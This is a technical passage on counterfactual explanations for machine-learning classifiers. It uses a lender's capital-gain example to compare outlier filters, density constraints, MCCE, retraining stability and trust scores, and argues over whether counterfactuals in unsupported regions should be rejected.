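| Live regions | 0.36 / 0.45 / 0.48 | 35% / 25% / 20% | 0.7 / 5.7 / 14.9 |
| Live regions with LOF limit | 0.44 / 0.51 / 0.54 | 20% / 10% / 10% | 0.8 / 6.0 / 20.2 |

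The LOF limit roughly halved the share of outliers and made the counterfactuals 13% to 22% more distant. With 20 people, though, a fall from 35% to 20% means only three fewer outliers. On the other two datasets, both about credit, the live-region search produced no outliers even without the limit.

Some outliers remained even with the limit, probably because the search compared each counterfactual with one neighbour and the final check used more than one. The third row of the table shows that LOF also flagged 15% to 30% of the real people whose rows served as counterfactuals, so a high LOF score doesn't prove that a row is unrealistic.

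*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses LOF as a filter in a search that aims to query the model as rarely as possible, for cases where each query costs money. Guerrero and Rojas compared ACE with three other methods on random forests. On a dataset of blood donors, ACE needed 63 queries on average, while the others needed 504 to 30,633. Its counterfactuals scored 0.85 for plausibility, where 1 is best, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for the others. But ACE's counterfactuals were on average 1.83 away from the original rows, compared with 0.65 for the closest method. The plausibility score is a version of LOF, so ACE's filter gave it an advantage on that score, but the choice of score doesn't affect the number of queries.

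### Density limits

A density limit requires rows like the counterfactual to be reasonably common among people with the desired label. In *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) write this as

minimise dist(x′, x) subject to h(x′) = y′ and p(x′, y′) ≥ δ,

where h is the classifier, y′ the desired label, p the estimated density and δ the threshold. They estimate the density with a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of several bell curves in many dimensions. To keep the search fast, they replace the sum with its largest term. The condition then means that x′ has to lie in an ellipsoid around the centre of at least one curve. They solve the problem once for each curve and keep the closest solution.

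The density estimate for a zero-inflated column depends on how many curves the engineers use. Of the lender's 1,000 approved applicants, 931 have no gain and 69 have a gain of 5,000. A single bell curve fitted to these values has a mean of 345 and a standard deviation of about 1,270. Its density at 2,500, where there are no applicants, is 200 times its density at 5,000, where there are 69. Two narrow curves, one at 0 and one at 5,000, would correctly give 2,500 a density of almost zero.

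The threshold can then cause the opposite mistake. Artelt and Hammer set δ to the median density of the training rows with the desired label, so about half of those rows can fail. If the two curves are equally narrow, the density at 0 is 13.5 times the density at 5,000. The median approved applicant has no gain, so the threshold would reject a gain of 5,000 for everyone.

The experiments covered five datasets and two simple classifiers, softmax regression (logistic regression for several classes) and decision trees. The limit increased the density of the counterfactuals in all ten comparisons and raised the time per search only from about 30 to 70 milliseconds. However, it also put the counterfactuals much further from the original inputs. With softmax regression, the median distance rose from 1.80 to 4.06 on the iris flowers and from 5.19 to 49.59 on a wine dataset. With a decision tree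 on house prices, it rose from 0.01 to 14.92. When the change is a thousand times larger than the model requires, the explanation no longer describes well where the model's boundary lies.

### Counterfactuals made from real rows

Instead of testing values after a search has chosen them, engineers can restrict the search to values that real people have. MCCE does this by building artificial rows one feature at a time. With age fixed, it would work as follows on the lender's data:

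1. Fit a decision tree that divides applicants by age into groups with similar capital gains. Fit another that divides them by age and capital gain into groups with similar incomes, and continue through the remaining features.
2. Find the refused applicant's group in the first tree and draw a gain at random from the real applicants in it. Use that gain to find her group in the second tree, draw an income, and so on. Repeat this until there are, for example, 50,000 artificial rows.
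3. Keep the rows that the network approves. Among these, keep the ones with the fewest changed features, then choose the closest.

Every value comes from the records, so a gain of 2,500 or 50,000 can't occur. Impossible combinations are unlikely if the trees learn the link between gains and sold assets, which they should with 100 examples of it.

A value that very few people have could still end up in the counterfactual. If one applicant in 10,000 had an unusual gain and the tree didn't separate her from the others, her gain would appear in about five of the 50,000 artificial rows. If the network overreacted to that gain, those rows would be among the few it approves, and the last step would probably choose one of them.

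Redelmeier and colleagues compared MCCE with other methods for 1,000 people in the Adult dataset. They also tested a simpler version that skips the sampling and chooses among the real rows. All distances in the table use normalised features.

| Method | Features changed | Total change | Distance to the five nearest rows | Valid | Seconds for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 48% | 1.2 |
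| DiCE | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Growing Spheres | 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 100% | 0.03 |
| Real rows | 3.4 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 100% | 0.1 |
| MCCE | 2.3 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 100% | 8.7 |

MCCE is a good compromise here. It is slower than the other methods in the table, but its trees can be reused, so generating counterfactuals for each additional person takes about two seconds. Choosing among real rows works less well with little data. In a separate test on 100 people, this approach found a valid counterfactual for 93% of them when it could use all the other rows, 65% with 1,000 rows and 13% with 100. It can also reveal a real person's record, which is a particular risk if only one person has that capital gain.

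Realistic values don't guarantee a useful explanation. For the 39-year-old man, MCCE raised the capital gain from 2,174 to 5,721, while CLUE, another method, raised it to 22,190. But MCCE also changed his census weight (the number of people his record is taken to represent), and nobody could act on that change.

### Disagreement among retrained models

All of these checks use the data. Another approach is to retrain the network and see whether the new version still gives the counterfactual the desired label. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, define the invalidation rate as the share of retrained networks that give the counterfactual a different label. When they changed only the random seed or a single training row, the networks gave inconsistent results up to 94% of the time.

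Earlier work on simpler models suggested that more distant counterfactuals are more stable. This makes sense in a linear model, because moving away from the only boundary makes the decision safer. Black and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, moving away from one piece of the boundary can bring the point closer to another. In their experiments, distance explained only about 5% of the variation in invalidation rates in all but one case. They recommend looking for counterfactuals where the network is confident and its output changes slowly.

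For the lender, counting changed labels can make a supported counterfactual look unsupported, or the reverse. A closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so a tiny change in the network will reverse the decision about half the time, whether or not the data support it. The spread of the logits is more informative. In the network with a slope of 0.022 and a standard error of 0.03, the logit at a gain of 50,000 has a standard error of 3.0, so the probability of approval could easily be anywhere from 5% to 95%. In the network with a slope of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.02, the boundary is at a gain of about 3,700, and the equivalent range is 46% to 54%.

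That second network also shows how an unsupported value can pass. At 50,000, its logit is 27.8 with a standard error of 2, so practically every retrained version would approve, even though they all continue a straight line that no records support.

Retraining with different seeds also misses part of the uncertainty, because every network learns from the same 100 applicants with a gain. Engineers can include this uncertainty by training each network on a new random sample of the rows, with repeats allowed.

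Retraining many networks takes a lot of computation, so people often use methods that need less. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) describe the weaknesses of several. The model's own probability is often too high. When they gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, it often assigned a probability of about 99% to a shirt being an eight. Generative models can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off, needs a network with dropout layers. Local outlier factor (LOF) does not use the class labels.

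They recommend trust scores, which divide an input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. A score above 1 means the predicted class is closer. The clothing pictures had significantly lower scores than real digits, and pictures that LOF flagged averaged 0.97, compared with 1.32 for the rest.

These results are for images, and the ratio has a weakness in the lender's case. At a gain of 50,000, the nearest approved and refused applicants both have gains of 5,000, so both are about 90 standard deviations away and the trust score is almost exactly 1. An ordinary applicant halfway between the two classes would get the same score, so a score near 1 is a reason to look more closely but doesn't distinguish a borderline case from one with no data nearby. The lender would need to check the two distances as well as their ratio.

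### The case for rejecting unsupported counterfactuals

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that explanations shouldn't depend on how a model behaves in regions where it had no training data. Models that fit the same data equally well make different predictions in those regions, so we can learn little from any one model's output there.

Their objection also applies to other kinds of explanation. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles the values in one column and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argue, in a paper that Freiesleben and König cite, that unrestricted shuffling forces a model to extrapolate. If the lender shuffled its capital-gain column, about 99 of the 100 gains would move to applicants who had none, and many of those applicants had sold no assets. About half of the changed rows would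 contain a gain the applicant didn't have, often in an impossible combination, and the importance score would depend heavily on how the network treats those rows. Shuffling only among applicants who sold assets would avoid this, but it would measure only how much the gain matters beyond the fact that an applicant sold assets.

### The case for keeping them

The opposing view is that the network does approve the refused applicant at 50,000, so an explanation that omits this is less faithful to the network. Freiesleben and König credit Chen and colleagues (2020) with distinguishing explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data".

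A theorem by Artelt and Hammer supports this view, although they present it as a practical advantage. If a classifier makes no errors on the real distribution, its closest plausible counterfactual doesn't depend on the classifier at all. The density condition already guarantees the desired label, so the condition on h is redundant and engineers can drop it. A second theorem extends this to classifiers that are accurate in the regions that matter for one person. On the iris data, the median distances for softmax regression and the decision tree were 1.80 and 1.19 without the density limit, and both were 4.06 with it. The theorem predicts equal distances if both classifiers were accurate enough.

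The plausible counterfactual in such a case describes the data, and any accurate model would produce the same one, so it can't be used to tell models apart. The lender's three equally good networks, for example, differ only above a gain of 5,025. A search restricted to real gains would return the same explanation for all three and would not reveal that two of them are badly wrong about large gains.

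### Advice, debugging and complaints

The two sides disagree less once the purpose of an explanation is clear. Freiesleben and König accept that testing a model outside its training data is useful for debugging and checking robustness. They argue only that most explanations have other purposes.

If the counterfactual of 50,000 is meant as advice, the lender should reject it. It is true of the current network, which would approve the applicant if she came back with that gain. But lenders retrain their models, and another version might well refuse her. She would also reasonably assume that the lender had experience with such gains, and might sell investments or delay an important purchase as a result.

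If the purpose is debugging, the same counterfactual is one of the most useful results the search can produce. It shows engineers that larger gains keep raising the network's score beyond the range of the records, which a plausibility filter would have hidden. They can then plot the logit for gains from 0 to 100,000, and add labelled rows, limit the effect of the column, or send applications with large gains to a loan officer. Altmeyer and colleagues' counterfactual training also uses such results to correct the network. However, a search targets inputs where the network's output is easiest to change, so finding a fault doesn't show that it affects many applicants. To find that out, the engineers need to count how many real applications have large gains.

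An applicant may also want to contest the decision. Freiesleben and König point out that age belongs in an explanation for someone who suspects age discrimination, even though it is useless as advice because nobody can become younger. Unsupported values can be useful in the same way. If the refused applicant has a gain of 50,000 that the lender failed to record, the counterfactual shows her that the error mattered. If she has no such gain, she may still want to know that the model treats large gains in a way that no past case supports.

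A lender should therefore keep a record of unsupported counterfactuals. It can leave them out of its advice, save them for its engineers, and disclose them with a warning to applicants who challenge a decision. The argument for rejecting them outright also assumes that someone already knows where the model becomes unreliable, which engineers often learn by examining unsupported counterfactuals.

### Checking a single counterfactual

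Engineers can combine the checks in four steps to assess a single explanation. The example is the refused applicant from the case where the lender approved 12 of the 100 applicants with a gain and the search returned 50,000.

1. **Count the rows near the new value.** Use the original column, before any compression, resampling or synthetic data, and choose a window such as 20% on either side. There are no applicants between 40,000 and 60,000, so the value is unsupported. For 5,000 there are 100. Twelve approvals out of 100 put the true approval rate between about 7% and 20%. Five applicants with no approvals would be compatible with any rate up to 45%, so a handful of rows is little better than none.
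2. **Check the combination.** Count how many of those applicants also resemble this one in the features that matter most to the decision, such as age and income. Then apply any rules that connect the columns. If the new row has a capital gain, the answer about sold assets has to be "yes". If changing that answer also changes the network's decision, the original counterfactual was wrong.
3. **Retrain the network.** Train perhaps 20 versions with different seeds and newly drawn samples of rows. Record the range of probabilities as well as the number of approvals. Here, about half the versions would approve a gain of 50,000, with probabilities spread over nearly the whole range. If all 20 agree but the first step found no rows, the value is still unsupported.
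4. **Report the result with the explanation.** The applicant could receive a statement like this: "A capital gain of 5,000, the largest in our records, would not have changed the decision. Our model would approve an application with a gain of 50,000, but we have no past cases to support this, so a loan officer would review it." The engineers should receive the row itself, the counts from the first two steps and the range of probabilities from the third.
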